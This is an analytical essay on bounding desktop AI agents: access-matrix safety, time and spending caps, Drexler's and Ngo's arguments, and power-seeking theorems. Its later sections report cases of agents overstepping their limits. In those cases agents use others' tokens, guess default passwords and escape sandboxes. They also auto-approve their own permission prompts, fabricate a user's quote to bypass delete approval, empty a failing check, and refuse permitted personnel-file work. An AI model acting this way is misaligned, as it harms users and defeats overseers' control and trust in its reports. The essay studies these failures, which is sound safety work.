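Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, examined whether an algorithm could answer such questions. They described permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object.

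A system also has a fixed set of commands that change the matrix. A command first checks that certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out one or more simple operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. The command for sharing a file, for example, is

if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file).

A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak the right.

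Tripunitara and Li give a small example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns one file, and the only rights are *own* and *read*. The system isn't safe for *own*, since Alice can create another file, which she will then own. It is safe for *read*, because the only command that grants *read* requires the person granting it to have *read* already, and nobody does. One can see this quickly, without searching through sequences of commands.

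Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in general. Safety is undecidable, which means that no program could take any protection system and any starting matrix and always give the right answer. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. The construction works like this:

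1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right named X over itself. The machine's current state, q, is another right of this kind, and it belongs to the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. For the rule "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and go into state p", the command checks for q and X, deletes them, enters Y in their place and gives p to the subject on the left.
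4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

The right named after the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could decide safety in every case could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

An algorithm can decide safety in a restricted system where every command carries out only one operation, though Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the matrix then has a fixed size and a finite number of possible contents. But with 10 subjects, 20 objects and 3 rights, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible matrices, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and the problem probably takes exponential time in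 the worst case. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a security textbook, in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in the proof about single-operation commands. They also proved that safety remains undecidable when the question is whether a particular subject can ever obtain a particular right over a particular object, which is closer to what the employee would want to know.

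The theorem rules out a universal checker, one that would take a description of any computer and its permissions and always report correctly whether the agent could gain a given right. As Harrison and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that a particular locked-down machine is impossible to check. If the virtual machine with the two signed-in sites offers no way to gain or pass on access, either on the machine or through the sites, the matrix never changes and anyone can read the answer from it. If the phone company lets customers add a second user to their account, the checker has to include that command, but the problem may still be easy. The employee's desktop is much harder to check, mainly because nobody has a full list of the commands its programs and online accounts provide.

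A machine that is safe in this sense can still be dangerous. If the agent pays the phone bill by mistake, it uses a right it already had, so no right leaks. The model also depends on the software enforcing the matrix. The sandbox flaw that Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited was a failure of enforcement, and analyzing the intended permissions would not have revealed it.

The model has a more basic problem with an agent that shares its user's account. Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing whether a right can leak, because an owner can always give rights away, which would make the answer trivial. Here the employee is the trusted subject and the agent is the one to test, but they share a row. Deleting that row removes the agent too, while keeping it leaves the agent with every right the employee has. The test makes sense only if the agent has its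 own row, for example because it runs under a separate account.

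## What limits on time, money and computation do and do not limit

Someone who gives an agent a whole desktop can still limit how long it runs and how much money and computation it uses. These limits are easy to set because every action passes through the harness, which can stop carrying actions out. They are also the most literal reading of Drexler's "bounded resources". They firmly cap what an agent consumes, but the cap they place on the damage it can do is often too high to be useful.

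### The limits in use

Developers can set several limits at once:

- A step cap limits how many times the agent may act.
- A timeout limits how long it may take, either over the whole task or for a single reply from the model.
- A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models process and that developers pay for.
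- A spending limit caps the bill for running the model.

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed and cost of agents under limits of this kind. It allowed up to 500 steps per task in some experiments and 100 in others. Each task had a deadline of 11 hours on two benchmarks and two hours on a third, and individual requests to the model had separate timeouts. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting averaged about six steps and 90 seconds per OSWorld task, so limits this generous mainly stop runs that have gone wrong.

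A step in these experiments is a batch of actions that the harness carries out before the model sees the screen again. GPT-6 Astra took about 19 actions in six steps, and in one set-up Kimi K3 took an average of 114 actions in nine steps. At Kimi K3's rate, a cap of 500 steps would allow more than 6,000 actions, and a single action may be a typed command that changes thousands of files.

A limit on the model's bill doesn't cover what the agent buys with its owner's card. The number of actions the limit allows depends on the model's price. The last column of the table follows from Aggarwal and colleagues' averages for OSWorld.

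| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task | Actions per task | Actions for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | $0.53 | 19 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | $0.39 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | $0.11 | 20 | 185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 75.6% | $0.02 | 49 | about 2,600 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash does about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but a dollar buys five times as many actions with Flash. If someone sets a $1 limit and later switches to a cheaper model, the agent can take more actions within the same limit.

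Restricting computation can make an agent take more actions. On its low reasoning setting, the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about 1,600 tokens per task, took 40 actions and scored 33.6%. On the medium setting, it wrote about 4,100 tokens, took 31 actions and scored 57.6%. With less reasoning, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. A tight token budget could plausibly have a similar effect, although a reasoning setting isn't a hard limit on tokens.

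### Consumption and harm

Suppose an agent may take at most K steps, with one action in each, and each step costs at most c. Then

consumption ≤ K × c.

A limit on spending holds whatever the agent does, and people can rely on it without understanding the task or the software. An agent limited to 50 steps at 2 cents each can't spend more than $1.

To get a similar bound on harm, let D(s) be the loss to the owner, in dollars, when the computer and everything connected to it are in state s. Let d be the most by which any one permitted action could increase that loss. The total loss after K steps is the sum of K changes, none of them larger than d, so

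harm ≤ K × d.

The cost c doesn't appear in the second formula. If one of the 50 steps can confirm a $5,000 transfer, then d is at least $5,000, and the bound on harm is at least $250,000 for an agent that can use only $1.

An agent is unlikely to come close to that figure, because the account would have to contain the money and a new transfer would have to be ready to confirm at every step. If each transfer takes ten steps to prepare and confirm, the agent can make five, for a loss of $25,000. But if the confirmation page is already open, an agent limited to one step can still lose $5,000, and that step costs 2 cents.

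The next table shows how tightening one thing at a time changes the two bounds, assuming transfers are the only possible harm.

| Change | Most the agent can use | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $250,000 |
| Cut the cap from 50 steps to 25 | $0.50 | $125,000 |
| Use a model that costs half as much per step | $0.50 | $250,000 |
| Have the bank refuse transfers above $20 | $1.00 | $1,000 |

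The bank's limit constrains the agent most. It limits the agent's authority, even though it is expressed as a sum of money. A limit on the account's total transfers would constrain the agent even more, because the agent couldn't exceed it by taking more steps.

For many actions, nobody can put a number on d. An email containing the company's customer list takes one click to send, and the loss depends on who receives it and what they do next.

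Step caps limit harm that builds up slowly. An agent with the meeting-room tool from earlier would need 1,600 calls to book every room for 20 days, and with a cap of five calls it can book five slots at most. A cap also stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, sending the same message. A cap of K actions puts every state outside Rₖ(s) out of reach, but on an ordinary desktop, sending an email, paying a bill and deleting a folder each take only a few actions.

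A limit can also cause harm by stopping the agent partway through a task. If an agent moving a dental appointment cancels the old one first and reaches the limit before booking the new one, the owner has no appointment.

### Resources outside the budget

The bound K × c covers only the resources the harness measures. An agent on a desktop can obtain and use others, which the bound does not count.

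One way is to open an account. Many online services give new users free storage or computing time, and an agent with access to the owner's email can complete the registration. If the browser is signed in to a cloud-computing company, the agent can also rent a server in a few clicks, and the bill goes to the owner. A server at $3 an hour, left on for 30 days, costs $2,160, none of which counts towards the agent's $1 limit. Or the agent can type a command that starts another program, which might be a second AI agent with its own access to a model. The harness doesn't count the second agent's steps.

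Drexler gives a more extreme example, a money-maximising system with open access to the internet. It might bet that a share price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. However much computation its developers allotted it, most of the resources it used would belong to other people.

That system has an open-ended goal, but a narrow task can also give an agent a use for more resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess leaves room for an enormous subgoal, turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The words "best possible" give the system no point at which to stop. An agent told to "find a flight to Lisbon for under $200" is finished as soon as it finds one, while an agent told to "find the cheapest flight to Lisbon" could always justify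 registering with one more travel site.

Drexler's remedy is to charge the system for the resources it uses. This works for resources that somebody meters. If a developer charges the agent for tokens but not for rented servers, the agent has, if anything, a reason to move work onto the servers.

### Effects that continue after the session

In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, each run is timed until the agent finishes or reaches its limit. Every new task begins from a fresh state, so almost nothing the agent did outlasts the session. On a personal computer, the agent's changes remain after the session ends, and so do the effects of anything it sent to the outside world.

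Suppose an agent asked to back up a folder schedules a job that copies it every hour. Scheduling the job takes one action, but the job then runs 8,760 times over the following year. If it contains a mistake, it may overwrite good copies with damaged ones long after the agent has stopped. Subscriptions, email forwarding rules and standing payments also keep operating once set up. A message is sent only once, but the sender usually can't take it back, and a recipient may act on it the following week.

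A timeout limits how long the agent works, but not how long its effects last. Drexler's limits on the objective are meant to make later effects "unintended, not actively optimized", which removes a motive for setting up a job that runs for years. But an hourly job can keep running after nobody needs it, even if the agent never intended that.

### Restricting what crosses the boundary

The most general of Drexler's other reasons for expecting bounds to hold is that developers can withhold information at a system's boundary. The system can infer some of what it isn't given, but not all of it, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article by knowing physics but no language. In a chain of systems, none can pass on information it lacks, however the messages are encoded. Developers can therefore control what a system does from outside without understanding its internal workings.

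The reasoning is sound for any boundary, including one around a whole computer, but the restriction excludes very little when the boundary contains an ordinary desktop. Drexler's translator has only the text that someone passes to it, while a desktop agent can look for information it wasn't given. Even if a developer leaves the owner's address out of the instruction, the agent can still find it if it is in the owner's email.

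Limits on memory have the same problem. A developer can clear the model's conversation history after every task, but an agent that saves a text file to the desktop can open it again the next day. To clear the file too, the developer has to reset the disk.

This argument still holds for a sealed virtual machine that the developer fills with one task's files and wipes afterwards. On a laptop with a browser and the owner's accounts, the boundary in practice extends to the whole internet, and what the owner is signed in to matters more than what the developer gave the model.

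### Optimizing for the task

Drexler argues that optimizing a system harder for a bounded task makes it less dangerous, not more dangerous as people often assume. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because anything that would let it do so would slow it down. Likewise, a well-optimized component of an AI system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But this depends on developers penalizing both resource use and side effects.

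Competition does give developers a reason to use fewer resources. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the fastest agents generated fewer tokens rather than generating them faster. But they judged agents by score, time and cost, and a developer who optimized for those three measures would have no direct reason to reduce side effects, except where a benchmark happened to check for them.

Pressure for speed may even make an agent less cautious. By default, GPT-6 Astra took nearly three actions for each look at the screen. When Aggarwal and colleagues made it look after every action, its score on the highest reasoning setting stayed at 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Looking less often saved time without lowering the score, but it gave the agent fewer chances to notice anything unexpected on the screen.

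Developers also optimize for a different target from the one Drexler had in mind. They optimize one model for many kinds of work, which gives it broad abilities even when a user's task is narrow.

Drexler suggests using a model of human approval to weigh side effects, trained on the huge record of how people react to what others do. Current language models could probably do much of this already. He notes that such a model can judge the consequences a plan predicts but may miss those nobody predicted. If the task were to download a phone bill, the model would reject a plan to pay it but approve a plan to click "Download bill", and the agent might then click "Submit payment" by mistake.

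When an agent controls a whole computer, optimization makes it focus more narrowly on its task only if developers penalize it for what it does to the computer, and not just for the time and tokens it uses.

### General knowledge in a bounded job

Drexler's argument that general skill can serve bounded jobs holds up better. He describes Google's translation research, in which one system learned to translate 12 language pairs with no more parameters than the company had used for a single pair. The system seemed to represent a sentence's meaning in much the same way in every language. As such systems improved, they drew on more and more general knowledge but still only translated. Drexler leaves open how many other jobs resemble translation in this respect.

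Computer use partly supports his view. Knowing about tax law, chemistry and French grammar does not make an agent more dangerous when it renews a library book. It may well make the agent safer, because the agent is more likely to understand a warning on the screen.

The translator is also a good example because its output is narrow. Whatever the system knows, its text does nothing until a person reads it or another program uses it. A computer-use agent also produces text, but if the selected window is a terminal, the computer runs that text as commands, and the agent's next input depends on what they did. General knowledge fits a bounded job well when the output is narrow, but an agent that can type into any program on a computer doesn't have a narrow output, so something else has to bound its job.

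### Ngo's objections

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that capable systems would stay bounded. He agreed with Drexler that AI services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

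He gives several reasons to expect unified agents to win:

- Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he didn't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays could share that work.
- People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build one system that has them and can pick up new tasks quickly.
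- Developers may train such a system by letting it interact fairly freely with simulated worlds. Using it as a service afterwards would not make it bounded in Drexler's sense.

The market for computer-use agents so far supports Ngo's point about efficiency, since companies sell one general model that works through the same screens people use. His point about training is harder to judge. Practice on many kinds of software clearly produces general skill, but that doesn't mean the agent has goals beyond its current task, and Drexler's distinction between skills and goals is a fair answer.

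Ngo also warns against using the word "service" too loosely. In Drexler's proposal, each service does a specific, known task. If any useful computation counted as a service, Ngo says, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the whole brain would still be as unsafe as any other general intelligence. Calling a desktop agent a form-filling service can mislead in this way, because the name describes the agent's current job without limiting what else the agent can do.

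He accepts that developers can train many services to be bounded and short-sighted. He worries more about an overseer that assigns work to other services, since it would need broad knowledge and might have to follow a plan for a very long time. An agent that manages a person's email and calendar for months and starts other agents when it needs them is much closer to such an overseer than an agent that fills in one form, even if every job it hands out is small.

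### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the idea that agents tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever their goals. It studies Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards multiplied by a discount rate γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay.

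Suppose an agent can either log out, which always ends in state A, or stay signed in and then finish in B or C. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and nothing else is rewarded. Logging out is best in two of the six possible orders, those where A has the 3, and staying signed in is best in the other four. If staying signed in led to nine possible end states instead of two, logging out would be best in only one in ten of the possible orders.

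The general result compares two actions. Suppose the options that follow one of them include a copy of the options that follow the other, apart from the names of the states. Take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, the action with more options is optimal in at least as many of these shuffles as the other action. The researchers also define the power of a state s:

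POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for s, V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the starting state's reward, which the agent can't change, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state for good or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

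Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by avoiding such a state if it can settle in others. In Pac-Man, these optimal policies tend to avoid being caught by the ghosts, even though most of the reward functions counted have nothing to do with the game's real score.

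If this carried over directly to desktop agents, they would tend to keep sessions open and resist being switched off, whatever their task. There are several reasons why it doesn't:

- It is about optimal policies. Language models learn imperfect ones, and Turner and colleagues themselves point out that learned policies are rarely optimal.
- It assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. A screenshot shows only a small part of a computer's state and nothing of what is happening on a distant server.
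- It counts every shuffle of the rewards equally. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones.
- It describes an agent that maximises a reward function. Developers use rewards to adjust a language model during training, and, as Drexler argues about reinforcement learning in general, this doesn't make the reward something that the trained system seeks.

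*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related criticism that such theorems depend on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals and the situations it faces. The paper still finds an important element of truth in the general idea. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, but they expect their main conclusions to apply more widely.

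In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to counting rearrangements of an agent's values, because an agent acts only on the values it has. If it values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would have led it to do something else.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all its states as one dull outcome, and the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

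This is a strong objection to predicting a particular agent's behaviour from the theorem. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and an agent can exceed a narrow task with much less power than that. He doesn't find it surprising that agents would try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. On a desktop, an agent might keep an administrator password for later or grant itself a permission that will save time.

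The theorem's average over reward functions may also describe a general-purpose agent better than it describes a translator, because developers train the agent on many different tasks. Staying signed in and gaining more permissions help with most of these tasks, so training that rewards finished tasks could make both habitual. This is a guess about training that Turner and colleagues did not prove, but it doesn't assume an optimal policy or an open-ended goal.

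### The human clerk

A fair reply is that offices have long given narrow jobs to people with general abilities and tools. A clerk who enters invoices has general intelligence, a computer, a telephone and often a key to the building, and could email the whole customer list to a competitor. People don't conclude from this that entering invoices is an unbounded job, so it seems unfair to conclude it when an agent does the job on the same computer.

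The reply is right that wide reach doesn't by itself make a job unbounded. Thorstad gives a reason why people with wide reach mostly behave well. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A clerk's restraint comes largely from the clerk's other values, and an employer benefits from it without having to write it into the job description.

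Employers don't rely on this alone. Many cap the amount a clerk can approve and require a second signature above it. These rules limit d, the largest effect of a single action, and they apply to honest clerks too. A clerk also has a name and a login, can lose the job, and enters invoices slowly enough that colleagues have some chance of noticing a mistake. An agent in its user's session has no separate identity in the records, and when a company runs a thousand copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

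Agents might have values something like a clerk's. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model need not take a narrow instruction as permission to do anything that serves it. A standard fear about earlier designs was that they would.

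But the question had an obvious answer, and GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do. A clerk usually needs restraint in smaller matters, such as not using a colleague's password when the expenses system locks up ten minutes before a deadline. Agents sometimes take such shortcuts, and neither a step cap nor a spending limit would prevent this, because typing a password takes one action and costs a few cents.

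## How agents exceed a narrow task without being told to

Agents sometimes take such shortcuts even when no attacker is involved and nobody suggests it. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for to get the task done. Anthropic calls this over-eagerness in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and has been trying to measure it in computer-use agents since early 2026.

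### Tasks that nobody could do as asked

Anthropic introduced its test of overreach in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Its researchers edited the containers for computer-use tasks so that the intended way of doing each task no longer worked. For example, the user might ask the agent to forward an email that isn't in the inbox. The agent should tell the user about the problem and ask what to do.

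The researchers also planted an obviously unacceptable way out, such as a hidden API or a set of credentials that would get the agent past a login page. Opus 4.6 used these slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it found workarounds of its own more often than earlier models did, including these:

- When the email was missing, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one itself from invented information and sent it.
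- In a program for managing code, the task was to tag an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and jobs. The project's repository didn't exist, so the agent created the repository and then created an issue to tag.
- When a web page's controls were broken, the agent often ran JavaScript code or called APIs that the site had exposed by accident. Its instructions were to use only the graphical interface.

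The invented email is probably the worst of these, because the recipient has no reason to doubt it and the agent can't take it back. A tool that could only forward mail would have prevented it by returning an error when there was no message to forward. A mail program also has a button for writing a new message, and an agent that controls the mouse can click it.

Anthropic ran the tasks under several system prompts (standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's request), some of which encouraged workarounds while others discouraged them. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 kept overreaching even when the prompt actively discouraged it. Developers often rely on such instructions. For example, the OSWorld prompt for GPT-5.4 includes an instruction to stay in the application already open for the task. Opus 4.6 broke a similar rule when it ran scripts on broken pages.

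### Whether the rate has fallen

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, released later that month, was by default substantially more likely to overreach than previous models, including Opus 4.6. It used the same kind of workarounds, such as writing the missing email. But a system prompt that discouraged them worked well on Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic considered the behaviour easy to reduce this way.

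Anthropic ran an updated version of the test on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, which overreached less by default than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 and responded better to prompts. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the model used a workaround in 13.3% of runs with a neutral prompt, compared with 24.0% for Opus 4.6. With a discouraging prompt, the rates were 3.8% and 31.6%. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, gives a rate of 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6 with the discouraging prompt.

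Opus 4.6 overreached more when the prompt told it not to, but chance may explain this, because similar tests have produced quite different figures for the same model. In one related test, Anthropic gives models impossible programming problems and checks whether they cheat. In February, it reported that Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of the problems with no special prompt and on 23% when the prompt discouraged cheating. When Anthropic returned to the test for Mythos Preview, the figures for Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*. All of the published percentages fit a test with 40 problems. If the test is that size, the model cheated on 9 problems in the first report and 15 in the second when the prompt discouraged cheating.

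By the same reasoning, a gap of seven or eight points between two prompts may mean very little. The gap between 31.6% and 3.8% is much harder to attribute to chance, and Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's rates as substantially lower.

Even a 3.8% rate adds up for an agent that someone uses every day. Suppose an agent at work meets five obstacles a week that it can't properly get past, such as a missing file or an expired login. It would overreach about ten times a year at 3.8% and about 35 times at 13.3%.

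The measure fell between February and Mythos Preview, but later cards don't show whether it kept falling. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its automated audit, in which one AI model probes another's behaviour, but the audit's overall score combines many kinds of behaviour. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with new computer-use tests whose results can't be compared with the earlier ones.

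### A login page without a password

The new tests came out of a problem Anthropic noticed while training Mythos 5.1. Part of the training was reinforcement learning on simulated computers, where an automatic check scored each attempt at a task. In a small fraction of tasks, the computer opened on a login page and the instructions didn't include a password.

A model couldn't finish such a task if it stopped at the login page, but it sometimes could if it guessed a common username and password, such as "admin" and "admin123", so the training rewarded guessing. In more extreme cases, models got past the page by creating new API keys, which are codes that give a program access to a service.

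Anthropic then built a separate test with login pages in containers that had not caused this problem in training. Every Claude model in public use tried to guess the credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 also made more serious attempts to break out of the set-up in around 20% of runs.

Many devices and internal systems still have default passwords, which an agent may well guess in a few attempts. Even failed guesses can do damage, because many sites lock an account after several wrong passwords.

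The finding also supports the suggestion that rewarding agents for finishing tasks can make gaining access a habit. Mythos 5.1's training had a specific fault, and Anthropic found that the habit carried over to other computers. It is less certain that the same fault explains why all the older models guess too, since each trained on a different mix of tasks. Models may also have learned from human writing that people try "admin" at a login page.

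Anthropic found that its training had rewarded models for guessing passwords, searching for files that contained the answers, and tampering with the container. On new computer-use tasks built to check whether these habits had spread, Mythos 5.1 showed this kind of behaviour about 15% of the time. An audit of every computer-use environment in the training mix found that around half either rewarded such behaviour or made it possible.

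Anthropic had tested the environments before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the openings. It also hadn't retested old environments after improving its checks. It has since removed the faulty environments from future training runs until it can improve them, and added others that penalise this behaviour. These changes came too late to affect Mythos 5.1.

Such openings are hard to close because a whole computer has so many. Anthropic notes that if a developer blocks the terminal, a model may find it can run code from the browser's console, or from a bookmark that contains JavaScript instead of an address. In about 0.2% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic had already detected the model increasing its own access after something blocked it, for example by reaching a command line from a graphical interface meant to prevent that. Telling models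 not to do this in the prompt didn't always work.

The rates range from 100% down to small fractions of a percent, largely because they are calculated over different sets of runs. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training, an automatic classifier detected attempts to find or use credentials the model shouldn't have in 0.43% of episodes. It detected none in a fixed set of older environments. Few of these episodes begin with the model's access blocked, whereas every run of the login test does.

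### What happened in ordinary work

Anthropic designed its February test because its own staff had already seen Opus 4.6 overreach while they were using it. Most of their work was programming, in which an agent acts mainly through typed commands, so these cases are about agents with a whole computer more than about agents with a mouse. Among those that Anthropic describes are the following:

- An employee asked the model to submit a code change to GitHub, but it wasn't signed in. Instead of asking the employee to sign in, it searched an internal system, found an access token that somebody had misplaced, and used it. Its reasoning showed that it had identified the token as another person's.
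- The model needed to search an internal knowledge base and had no tool for it. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer and used it to post a question to a bot in a public channel, under the user's name.
- The model used a feature of an internal tool that required it to change a setting whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`.
- One of the model's own processes seemed to have stopped working. The model shut down every process that the user had running on that system.

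The two tokens are examples of ambient authority. Somebody had intentionally given the model broad permissions on a computer that happened to contain the file with the Slack token, but nobody had decided that an agent looking up a question should be able to post messages as the employee. The misplaced GitHub token is a more extreme case, because the model acted with the authority of a person who had nothing to do with the task.

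Other models also exceeded their tasks. While trying to fetch Slack messages, Sonnet 4.6 searched the file system for login tokens and for a key to decrypt the browser's cookies. In another case, Anthropic saw it replace a failing code-formatting check with an empty script. According to *Section 4a*, an early version of Mythos Preview was told to stop one evaluation and stopped all evaluations for every user.

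In some cases, models bypassed the need for a person's approval. Anthropic describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview that tried to start a second agent without any permission checks, but the system blocked it. The model then started the agent with the normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever the new agent asked for permission. In September, Anthropic reported a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something. It supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please" and attributed it to the user, who had never written it.

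These incidents are rare. Anthropic's monitoring detected Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which are single replies from the model. The rate per task could be higher because a task can take many replies. If the incidents were spread evenly, up to 1% of tasks that take 100 replies could include one. The monitoring covers use by Anthropic's own staff, who mostly do technical work on systems they know well.

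Outside Anthropic, the programmer Simon Willison described in June 2026 how a coding agent had opened web browsers without being asked to. This single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is interesting mainly because the agent went from one kind of access to another on its own. A user who gives an agent a terminal for programming may not realize that the terminal can start a browser, and that the browser may be signed in to the user's accounts.

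### Requests with nothing visibly wrong

In all of Anthropic's tests, the agent faces an obstacle. Three other projects have studied what agents do when the request itself appears normal.

BLIND-ACT is a benchmark of 90 tasks, built on OSWorld, that tests for blind goal-directedness, a tendency to keep pursuing a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. In some tasks, the instruction sounds harmless until the agent opens the file it refers to. Others are ambiguous, so the agent must either guess what the user meant or ask. In the rest, the goal is contradictory or impossible. The nine models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed this behaviour in about 81% of cases on average. Prompts that told the agents to be careful lowered the rate, but much of the behaviour remained. All nine models are old by now, so the results are a better guide to the kind of mistake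 than to how often current agents make it.

AutoElicit works more like a search than a benchmark. It starts with a harmless instruction and has an AI model change the wording slightly. It then runs a computer-use agent on the new version and uses what the agent did to choose the next change. Each version must remain something a real user could plausibly write. This search elicited hundreds of harmful actions from agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though none of the instructions asked for harm.

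OS-BLIND also uses requests that look ordinary as worded. The harm comes from what the agent finds on the computer or from how it carries out the work, and most of the agents tested went ahead in most of the tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to share a project folder with a client, and the folder also contains a spreadsheet of staff salaries. The agent can do exactly what the instruction says and still do something that the user would have stopped. (Some of the benchmark's tasks place hostile content on the screen, which is a separate problem.)

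The salary case isn't strictly overreach, because the agent stays within the words of its task, but the narrow instruction still fails to bound the result. Users have many conditions they don't write down, and the designer of a narrow tool can build some of them in. For example, a tool for sharing project folders might leave out any file marked as confidential. On a desktop, the agent has to identify and apply such conditions itself.

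### Safety training on a graphical screen

Training is therefore mostly what restrains an agent on a desktop, and some evidence suggests that this training worked less well on graphical screens than elsewhere. In a small pilot for the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic gave its auditing model a sandboxed desktop with ordinary applications, such as a word processor and a spreadsheet. The auditor could put files on the desktop and then try to get Opus 4.6 to misbehave while using the desktop.

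When using a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 helped with some harmful requests that it refused, or nearly always refused, in a text conversation. In one case it entered dangerous instructions in a spreadsheet, and in another it helped keep accounts for what was clearly a criminal gang. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in graphical settings. The earlier Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

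Anthropic found Sonnet 4.6 "noticeably more erratic" on a graphical desktop, where it was sometimes too compliant and sometimes too cautious. It completed simple spreadsheet tasks for obviously criminal businesses, but refused the same tasks without a graphical interface. It also refused some harmless work, such as handling a company's password-protected personnel files, even though the user had directly asked it to and supplied the password. Clear overreach was also more common on the desktop.

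Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a harmful request is harder to recognise when it is spread over a screen. In a conversation, the user states the harmful purpose, whereas on a desktop it may be in a column heading while the model takes ordinary steps such as finding the right cell and typing a number. Most safety training may also have taken place in conversations, but this is also a guess.

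Earlier models misbehaved more with a graphical desktop than with a coding tool, but the gap seems to have narrowed with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported major improvements in how Mythos Preview handled misuse on graphical desktops, where it said progress had been slower. The audit scores misbehaviour on a scale where 1 is close to none and higher is worse. *Section 4a* puts Mythos Preview at about 1.4 on graphical desktops and earlier models at 2.6 to 2.7. With a coding tool instead, Mythos Preview also scored about 1.4, while the earlier models scored 1.8 to 2.0.

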